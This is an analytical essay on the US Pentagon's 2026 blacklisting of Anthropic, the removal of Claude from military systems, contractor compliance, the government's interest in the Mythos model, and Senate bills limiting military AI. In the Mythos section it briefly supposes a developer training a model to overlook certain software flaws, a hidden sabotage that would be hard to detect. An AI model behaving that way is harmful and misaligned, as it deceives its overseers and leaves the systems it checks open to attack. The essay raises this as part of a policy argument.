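1789 Capital, Donald Trump Jr.'s firm, was the best-known investor to walk away, giving up an investment worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Given its connections, the firm might have stayed away because of Anthropic's politics alone.

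Even so, Anthropic's revenue grew in the spring, as the government pointed out in the California case. The growth suggests that the blacklisting had not crippled the company, an outcome the court had considered a real danger. It doesn't prove that the company exaggerated, because the injunction protected it from the worst case and total revenue can rise while sales to defense contractors fall. The forecast for defense revenue may even have been nearly right, at least for work on Pentagon contracts, since the department had stopped using Claude by October.

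### Getting Claude out of the Pentagon

Emil Michael expected minimal disruption because the department was already adopting other AI systems, MeriTalk reported. But on March 17 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it would take more than a month even to begin moving off the Anthropic products then used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

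Some parts of the military moved sooner. Colonel Arlon Smith said on March 20 that the Marine Corps would not use Claude in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's intelligence and targeting software, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. Replacements took longer to arrange. The Pentagon announced its eight suppliers for classified networks on May 1, but DefenseScoop noted that it was unclear whether all of them had the necessary security approvals.

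On September 10, Michael estimated that the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified work to other models. He said it had finished moving Maven and other Palantir work "months ago" and would move the rest by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon had ordered the removal of Anthropic's products in March and allowed 180 days, so it missed its original deadline by up to four weeks. On October 5, the BBC reported that the department had stopped using them, including in Maven.

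That is fairly quick for a model that had been on classified networks since 2024, but nobody has published what the transition cost. Circlo, which seems to be rewriting another outlet's report, says staff went back to Excel for some data analysis that Claude had done, and programmers were frustrated at losing Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It also says Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven, which it had built using Claude Code. These details are plausible but secondhand, and they date from early in the transition.

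Michael called the change "great". He said troops using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and that Grok was far faster than either. He had a strong incentive to say this, and he gave no test results. The comparison may also be unfair to Claude, since the Pentagon was presumably not installing new versions of a model it was removing.

An anonymous official who paid for Claude at home gave Vincent a much gloomier account of the Pentagon's AI, saying he or she could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. Most of that gap probably wasn't caused by the blacklisting. The official was complaining about GenAI.mil, which never had Claude, and about missing features such as AI agents and access to email, which a better model would not have supplied. The blacklisting did rule out adding Claude to GenAI.mil, which the two sides had been discussing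 in the fall of 2025.

The Pentagon would have had to spend some of this money even without the dispute. Michael said that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless, because any developer can fall behind. He's right, but the Pentagon could have added a second supplier without removing the first.

### What contractors had to find and remove

Removing Claude was harder for contractors than replacing one chatbot with another, because many had used it to write code, test products for security and find vulnerabilities. Four trade groups told the D.C. Circuit in April that code written with Claude's help becomes part of the product and can't be cleanly extracted, and that a contractor often can't tell which lines Claude helped to write (TechNet, *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner*, 2026).

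Suppose a company makes drones for the Air Force, and its engineers used Claude in 2025 to write some of the navigation software. Claude itself doesn't run on the drone. The company can cancel its subscriptions in an afternoon, but it may not know whether it also has to find and rewrite the code written with Claude. Rewriting that code would mean testing the replacement and perhaps repeating a security certification.

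The March order required contracting officers to notify contractors within 30 days, and contractors to confirm in writing within 180 days that they complied. It prohibited waivers, and only the department's chief information officer could grant exemptions, which had to be temporary and were limited to "rare and extraordinary circumstances". The trade groups complained that officials often wanted answers within days or weeks. Some of their members expected to need at least six months to replace Claude, and some had found no adequate substitute for certain tasks.

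The trade groups were arguing for Anthropic in court and had an interest in making the burden sound heavy. They gave no total cost and named no affected companies. But lawyers advising contractors, rather than arguing the case, described much the same confusion.

By July, offices in the same agency were sending contractors different forms with different deadlines, according to Mayer Brown's *DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026). The law firm had seen a checkbox form so badly worded that a company could arguably tick either box. Some prime contractors wrote their own questionnaires, which asked whether any lower-level supplier used Claude and whether the company planned to use it. Many ended with a reminder of the False Statements Act, which makes it a crime to lie to the government.

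Mayer Brown advised companies to answer narrowly. It told contractors to check first whether their contracts contained the relevant supply chain clause, then list where they used Claude and certify only what they had verified. It also advised them to record the costs of removing Claude, which they might be able to recover from the government. The drone maker could then keep using Claude for commercial customers and explain why that work fell outside the request.

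Lawyers writing in the spring were also not very worried about commercial use. JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* told companies that they could do business with both Anthropic and the military as long as they kept Claude out of the restricted work. But after the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation in September, attorneys at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to remove Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

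The ruling didn't require contractors to ban Claude from the whole company, but that may be the cheapest way to comply. Otherwise, a large contractor would have to track which employees used Claude on which project, and one mistake could lead to a false certification. If many contractors chose a company-wide ban, Anthropic would lose commercial sales that the designation did not cover, and the effect would be similar to the ban on all business with Anthropic that the government had stopped defending in court. The number of contractors that have done so is unknown.

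### The government's interest in Mythos

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other officials were trying to get Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. On April 7 the company announced Project Glasswing, a program for using Mythos to find and fix weaknesses in important software. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access and offered national security customers free help. Amodei met senior White House officials on April 17 for talks that Anthropic called "productive and constructive".

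News reports from around that time, cited by the District Court, said that the White House budget office was working out how agencies could use Mythos and that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun to deploy it. NASA had cut off at least some access to Anthropic's services only weeks earlier. The NSA's use is harder to explain because the agency belongs to the Pentagon, which had just ordered all of its components to remove the company's products. The public does not know whether the NSA received an exemption, or whether the Pentagon's October statement that it had stopped using Anthropic's products covered Mythos.

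Anthropic's supporters saw the interest in Mythos as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. TechNet pointed to an "apparent tension" between the designation and the reported use, and Lin drew a similar conclusion. Michael treated Mythos as a separate national security matter. According to MeriTalk, he said of Anthropic, "They're not going to be a vendor to the Department of War."

There is a case for Michael's distinction. If Mythos reports a flaw in a program, an engineer can check the report before changing anything, whereas an officer using Claude during an operation may have no time to check. Refusing to use Mythos could also leave the government behind attackers who had similar tools. But a developer that wanted to harm the United States could train such a model to overlook certain flaws, and the NSA would find this very hard to detect, so it makes little sense to trust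 a developer suspected of sabotage with that work. The government's behavior is easier to understand if its real objection was to Anthropic's contract terms or public criticism rather than the safety of its models.

Administration officials also made conflicting statements about Anthropic. In April, Trump said that Anthropic was shaping up and that a deal with the Pentagon was possible, according to a CNBC report cited by the trade groups. In early September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick indicated that Anthropic and Trump were "in tune", according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). Michael promptly reaffirmed the blacklist. Curi (2026) took this as a sign that the administration was not entirely aligned, in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*.

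### Did other companies fall into line?

Michael said in May that "the whole industry" agreed to serve the department in the same way, "except for one". Fear of being punished like Anthropic mostly doesn't explain this, given the timing. By February 27, OpenAI, Google and xAI had already agreed to let the Pentagon use their tools in any lawful scenario, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). xAI had accepted the same standard for classified work before Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum.

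OpenAI made its terms stricter after the blacklisting by adding wording against domestic surveillance. The blacklisting is more likely to have deterred Google, which signed its classified agreement two months later. But Google had dropped its pledges on weapons and surveillance a year earlier, and it wanted the business. Hegseth's January order had made the clause a condition of that business for everyone, so a company might have accepted it just to avoid losing a sale.

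The evidence about speech is mixed too. Microsoft, several trade groups, and employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court after the blacklisting, which suggests that the industry was not thoroughly intimidated. But the trade groups told the California court that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 people working in AI warned that the government's actions would "chill open deliberation" about the technology's risks.

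Lin found that the punishment would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, which was enough for a retaliation claim. But that finding is a judgment about likely effects and doesn't identify a company that kept quiet.

The September ruling increased the risk to other suppliers. On October 20, 17 former national security officials urged the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, including former director of national intelligence Avril Haines and former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan. They warned that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors" and let any administration punish companies that fell out of favor, as Vincent (2026) reported for DefenseScoop. They also noted that no other appeals court can interpret the 2018 law differently, because Congress sent all such cases to the D.C. Circuit.

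This is a reasonable prediction about incentives. A supplier considering a usage restriction now has to consider that it could lose all its Pentagon work, including work for other companies, and not just the contract it is negotiating. But a frightened company would probably drop the restriction before proposing it, and the public would never find out. An internal document or a negotiator's testimony showing that a vendor gave up a term because of what happened to Anthropic would be stronger evidence, but none appears to be public.

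## Who should set the limits?

If suppliers stop proposing usage restrictions, the remaining limits on military AI will come from the Pentagon and Congress. The Trump administration thinks that is where they belong. Anthropic and many of its supporters think a company may also set limits on its own product. Some other critics want Congress to decide, and others think even Anthropic's restrictions allowed far too much.

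### A "private veto"

The administration argues on democratic grounds that the government should set the limits. Voters can remove a president, who can remove a defense secretary, but nobody elected Amodei. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, makes a careful version of this case. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he objects to one that becomes part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

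He has a point, because selling with conditions is different from refusing to sell. A commander who never had Claude plans without it, but one whose staff has relied on it for two years may run into a restriction in the middle of a war. In 2022 Elon Musk declined a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite internet service to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. Whatever his reasons, a businessman's decision affected another country's military operation. People who admire Amodei's restrictions might not want every executive to have that power.

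Musk could refuse because his company ran the satellites, but Anthropic had no such control over Claude on classified networks, so its "veto" was really a promise by its customers. Hegseth's department signed an agreement with Anthropic in July 2025, while the restrictions were in force. The president's appointees therefore accepted the restrictions, which makes them at least partly the appointees' decision.

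Accountability also requires the public to know what officials are doing. Voters could not object to the bulk collection of Americans' phone records while the program was secret, and they would know just as little about a classified AI program.

Thayer argues that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage, which is close to what the D.C. Circuit majority held. That risk is a good reason for the Pentagon to insist on its clause and buy elsewhere if a vendor refuses. It is a weaker reason to blacklist the vendor, because the Pentagon could have replaced Claude without declaring Anthropic a security threat.

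The two sides disagree less about the role of human judgment than about who may require it. According to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*, Vice President JD Vance urged officers in a late May speech at the Air Force Academy to be "jealous and selfish about your role as the decision maker in warfare". That advice is consistent with Amodei's position, but the administration objected to a supplier making human judgment a contract requirement.

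### The maker's right to refuse

On weapons, Anthropic argues that a manufacturer knows where its product fails and shouldn't have to sell it for those uses. Companies also refuse sales for moral reasons. In 2016 Pfizer told its distributors not to resell certain drugs to prisons for lethal injections. Executions were legal and the customers were state governments, but Pfizer did not want its medicines used to kill people. Like Anthropic's restrictions on Claude, Pfizer's had to pass through other companies to reach the final customer.

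The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026), a free-market group, liked this argument and supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. But it conceded that the government may refuse to contract with a company that can't meet its terms. It objected to the punishment that followed, which it thought would hurt taxpayers by limiting the AI products agencies could use.

The trade groups led by TechNet argued that technology companies will reconsider whether selling to the government is worth the risk if an agency can turn a disagreement over commercial terms into a security finding. So far the largest companies have not been deterred. Eight of them joined the Pentagon's classified networks on May 1, nine days after the groups filed their brief. Smaller companies may be more cautious, since they have less money for lawyers and could lose most of their business at once.

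A manufacturer's knowledge also has limits. Suppose attack drones are approaching a base and the gun crews can stop only half of them. A model that misidentifies one target in 20 may be too unreliable for most purposes but still be the commander's best option. The commander knows what will happen without Claude, even if Anthropic knows more than its customer about how Claude fails. Anthropic's proposed exception for missile defense "and similar uses" might have covered this case. But by offering it, the company accepted that whether a model should be used depends partly on circumstances the company can't judge.

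Anthropic can't rely on expertise to defend the surveillance restriction, but it can refuse as a matter of conscience, as Pfizer did. That refusal covers only Anthropic's own product, so it wouldn't protect Americans from the surveillance Anthropic declined to take part in if Grok can build the same profiles of them.

### Who supported Anthropic in court

Anthropic's supporters in the D.C. Circuit came from across American politics. According to the docket, the libertarian Cato Institute signed a brief with EFF, the digital rights group. Leon Panetta, a defense secretary under President Obama, filed another with the Institute for Security and Technology. Others came from 149 former judges, Catholic theologians and ethicists, and a group of investors joined by a teachers' union.

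The case was about whether Hegseth could lawfully exclude Anthropic, so these briefs did not necessarily endorse the company's restrictions. A former judge could think Hegseth had broken the law and still consider Amodei's contract terms foolish. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) praised Anthropic's position on surveillance but left autonomous weapons outside the scope of their brief.

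Former service secretaries, the civilian heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force, filed a brief for Anthropic, at first together with retired senior officers. Their support is significant because people who have run the armed forces evidently do not all believe that the military needed this designation to keep control of its operations.

Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, also supported Anthropic. The worry that punishing the company would discourage open discussion of AI's risks does not depend on whether the two red lines were in the right place. Engineers' knowledge of a model's failures is useful to the Pentagon only if they are willing to share it.

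### Do the two red lines permit too much?

Some opponents of military AI think Anthropic had conceded most of what mattered before the dispute began. It allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, and its weapons restriction still let Claude recommend targets for an officer to approve. The surveillance restriction protected only Americans. Neither restriction protected an Iranian whose phone records went into a targeting system.

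The Google employees who asked their company to refuse all classified work took a much stricter view than Anthropic. Pope Leo XIV was also stricter on lethal decisions. He declared it "not permissible" to entrust them to AI, NOTUS reported, whereas Amodei allowed that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defense. The pope's objection would remain even if the models became perfectly reliable.

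Critics have made a similar complaint about Congress. One of them, González, told Responsible Statecraft, a magazine that favors military restraint, that it was "misleading" to suggest the proposed legislation would "prohibit" the military's use of AI. He is right, judging by the available texts. The main Senate proposals regulate military AI and forbid a few uses, but they are also based on the assumption that the Pentagon will use much more of it.

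One good reply to the critics is that a narrow restriction can win agreement from people who would reject a broad one. Even the Pentagon said it had no interest in the uses Anthropic wanted to forbid. Another is that a ban on all help with targeting could lead to deaths, because a model might detect a school that planners had missed beside their target.

That benefit is only a possibility, because no public evidence shows whether Claude or Grok has made American strikes more careful or just more frequent. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, said people need confidence that AI will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered". The strike on the school in Minab is a reason to doubt that human approval alone gives them that confidence, though nobody has established whether Claude had any role in the strike.

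A developer could refuse all military work, but it would then have no influence over how the military used other companies' models. That is a weak argument for staying, because the companies that stayed have not had much influence either. A rule that protects foreigners from bad targeting would probably have to apply to every vendor, which a contract with one vendor can't do.

### The case for Congress

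A statute would meet some of the objections to letting either the Pentagon or Anthropic set the limits. Elected officials would write it in public, as Thayer's argument about accountability requires, and a new defense secretary could not cancel it. Because the Pentagon's own "any lawful use" contract language permits only legal uses, a new prohibition would also cover Grok and Gemini without any developer having to negotiate for it.

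Civil liberties groups make the strongest case for a law on surveillance. The brief attached to ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) describes tracking tools and personal data that parts of the Pentagon have already bought. Special Operations Command paid for Locate X, which lets users draw a shape on a map, see the phones inside it and follow one of them elsewhere. Military customers also bought location data from X-Mode, a company that paid developers to put its code in their apps, including a weather app and popular Muslim prayer and dating apps. Five defense organizations, including the National Security Agency and Cyber Command, bought internet traffic records that can reveal which websites a person visits.

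Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, said that if the agency had used traditional methods to collect the kind of data that is sold commercially, "you'd keep it in a safe". But the Defense Intelligence Agency required only internal approval to search the American phone location data it had bought. The ACLU and CDT therefore called the Pentagon's promise to use AI only for "lawful" purposes "cold comfort".

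Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, made the same argument about both weapons and surveillance. "We have really no guidelines for you all, really no law," she said at an Armed Services Committee hearing, in remarks reposted by Newswav. She blamed Congress for this, not the witnesses. Her claim that there is "really no law" was an exaggeration, because the law of war and surveillance statutes already apply to AI. But no statute deals directly with the uses Anthropic and the Pentagon argued about.

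Congress might never act, however, just as it failed to pass the 2024 bill on data purchases. A model developer that waits for a statute may have to supply its model for the disputed use in the meantime. A statute can also become outdated, particularly if it regulates a specific technique, and officials can secretly interpret it broadly, as they did with the phone records program.

These are reasons to write the law carefully and check how the Pentagon follows it. They also give some support to contract restrictions, which might protect people while Congress decides. But they don't make a developer a good permanent substitute for a legislature. Anthropic could change its policy next year, as OpenAI and Google changed theirs, and voters would have no say in it.

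### What the Senate bills would have changed

Senate Democrats began drafting limits soon after the blacklisting, as Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026) reported on March 11. Six days later, Slotkin introduced a bill only a few pages long. Its surveillance clause is the part most relevant to the failed negotiations.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026) would forbid the Pentagon to use AI to monitor, track, profile or target people inside the country without an "individualized, articulable legal basis". The ban would apply wherever the data came from, including purchased data, which Michael and Amodei could not agree on. Because the legal basis must be individualized, an agency that wanted to profile a million phone owners would need one for each of them, and having bought their records would not be enough.

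This clause would have given Anthropic most of what it wanted on surveillance. It is broader in one respect than a restriction on surveilling "Americans", because it also protects foreigners in the United States, but it leaves out Americans abroad and does not apply to civilian agencies such as the FBI. The bill also creates no penalty and gives people under surveillance no new right to sue, so the Pentagon would still do most of the enforcement.

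The weapons clause is much weaker than Slotkin's office suggested. The office said the bill would stop the Pentagon from firing autonomous weapons to kill "without human authorization", according to MeriTalk, but the text requires "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". Directive 3000.09 already sets nearly the same standard, so a missile battery could still fire by itself if a commander had set suitable limits and someone was supervising it.

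But the bill would require other uses of AI in autonomous weapons to follow the version of the directive dated January 25, 2023. Hegseth could no longer loosen those rules just by issuing a new directive. He could waive the weapons restrictions for a particular system for up to a year at a time, but only by certifying that extraordinary circumstances required it and that, under equivalent conditions, the system was no more likely than trained operators to produce a result the commander did not intend.

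The Pentagon could use that comparison to test Amodei's worry about reliability. The test may be hard to apply, because the department needs a documented error rate for people doing the same job. Still, it is better than relying on the developer's opinion of its model, and its result can change as models improve.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed stricter limits on June 2. Her bill would generally bar fully autonomous weapons but allow semi-autonomous systems for missile defense and for identifying and prioritizing targets. It would also forbid using AI to analyze or track individual "U.S. persons in the United States", with narrow exceptions, according to her office. These terms come closest to Anthropic's two red lines.

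Senator Gillibrand would also have the department label certain uses "high-consequence", including lethal targeting, domestic surveillance and cyber operations. According to her office's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act Section by Section* (2026), a senior official would have to approve these uses in writing after realistic testing and a legal review. The Pentagon would normally have to give Congress 15 days' notice before putting them into operation, but in an emergency it could give notice up to 48 hours afterwards. Under these rules, members of Congress would have learned about Claude's role in targeting from the Pentagon instead of the press.

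Senator Adam Schiff of California focused on who is responsible for strikes. The U.S. Senate's *HALO Act of 2026* (2026), short for Human Authority in Lethal Operations, covers AI that recommends or ranks targets in a weapon system as well as AI that attacks them. A designated commander would be accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much the AI contributed. The system would have to record its targeting data, its logic and the operators' actions in enough detail for a later review.

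This bill addresses the critics' concerns about approved strikes better than Anthropic's contract did. If a model misidentified a school, investigators might be able to see what it had recommended and what the officer had checked. But the bill defines the designated commander as the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the system. That person could be too senior to examine individual targets, and would then be accountable mainly for other people's decisions.

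Schiff would also bar an unmanned weapon from selecting and attacking new targets by itself after it loses communications. The rule would apply to a drone whose communications are jammed, which OpenAI's Boaz Barak considered the most likely use of full autonomy. It would give an enemy a reason to jam drones, but many commanders might accept that to avoid an attack nobody could stop.

### The committee's compromise

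The Senate Armed Services Committee put its own version into the annual defense policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, which it finished on June 10. The Arms Control Association traced most of the AI text to a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island. The Republican majority accepted that text into the draft. The committee also used substantial parts of Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*.

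The text would put the directive's review process and its phrase about human judgment into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, or shut it down. The Pentagon would keep records of how systems selected targets, and collect reports of failures and near misses in a central repository. The committee would also ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, an issue that was not part of the dispute with Anthropic.

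The draft would ban using AI or autonomous technology to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The Arms Control Association found its surveillance protections less specific than those in the other Democratic proposals. The difference could matter a lot, because the Pentagon and Anthropic had already agreed on some general wording and fallen out over the details of purchased data.

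| Proposal | A missile battery that fires without approval | Profiles of a million Americans from purchased phone data |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's terms | Barred, except for missile defense and similar uses | Barred |
| Slotkin's bill | Allowed with appropriate human judgment and supervision | Barred without an individualized legal basis |
| Gillibrand's bill | Generally barred | Barred, with narrow exceptions |
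| Senate committee's text | Allowed with appropriate human judgment, supervision and a way to stop it | Apparently barred, but in less specific terms |

The committee wanted the military to use autonomous weapons. It told the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the bill would create a new combatant command for autonomous systems, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported. The bill would mainly make the existing rules harder for a defense secretary to remove. How well the rules worked would depend partly on the operational testing office, which would have to check the weapons under realistic conditions. The Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

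### Where the bills stand

None of these proposals appears to have become law. Gillibrand had no cosponsors when she announced her bill and planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the defense bill, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026). Slotkin expected the committee to include her text and saw this as evidence that the parties agreed. The committee's eventual wording resembles hers, but its looser language on surveillance suggests the agreement had limits.

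The committee approved the defense bill by 18 votes to 9. On July 14, a motion to begin considering it in the full Senate failed because it received 50 votes to 46 and needed 60 (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). That vote is weak evidence of senators' views on the AI provisions, which are a small part of a bill authorizing more than a trillion dollars. Senators tried again on July 27, but in mid-October *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still listed only a committee version for the Senate.

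The House had passed its own bill by July 22. Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, proposed an amendment requiring a review of the risks of military AI, including autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, according to the House Rules Committee (2026). It is unclear whether the House adopted it, but a review would not have forbidden anything the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic. The two chambers normally have to agree on one text before the president can sign it, so the Senate's limits could still change or disappear. On October 22, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include strong limits.

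Lawmakers seem to have paid much less attention to retaliation against vendors. Slotkin's bill does not mention suppliers, and the known AI provisions in the committee's text regulate the Pentagon's use of the technology, not its treatment of companies. Either measure could have removed much of the original disagreement over surveillance. But if a developer asked for a stricter limit than the new law required, the Pentagon could still try to exclude it under Section 4713. Congress could prevent that by amending the 2018 law to require evidence of hostile intent, which is roughly how Judge Henderson already reads it.
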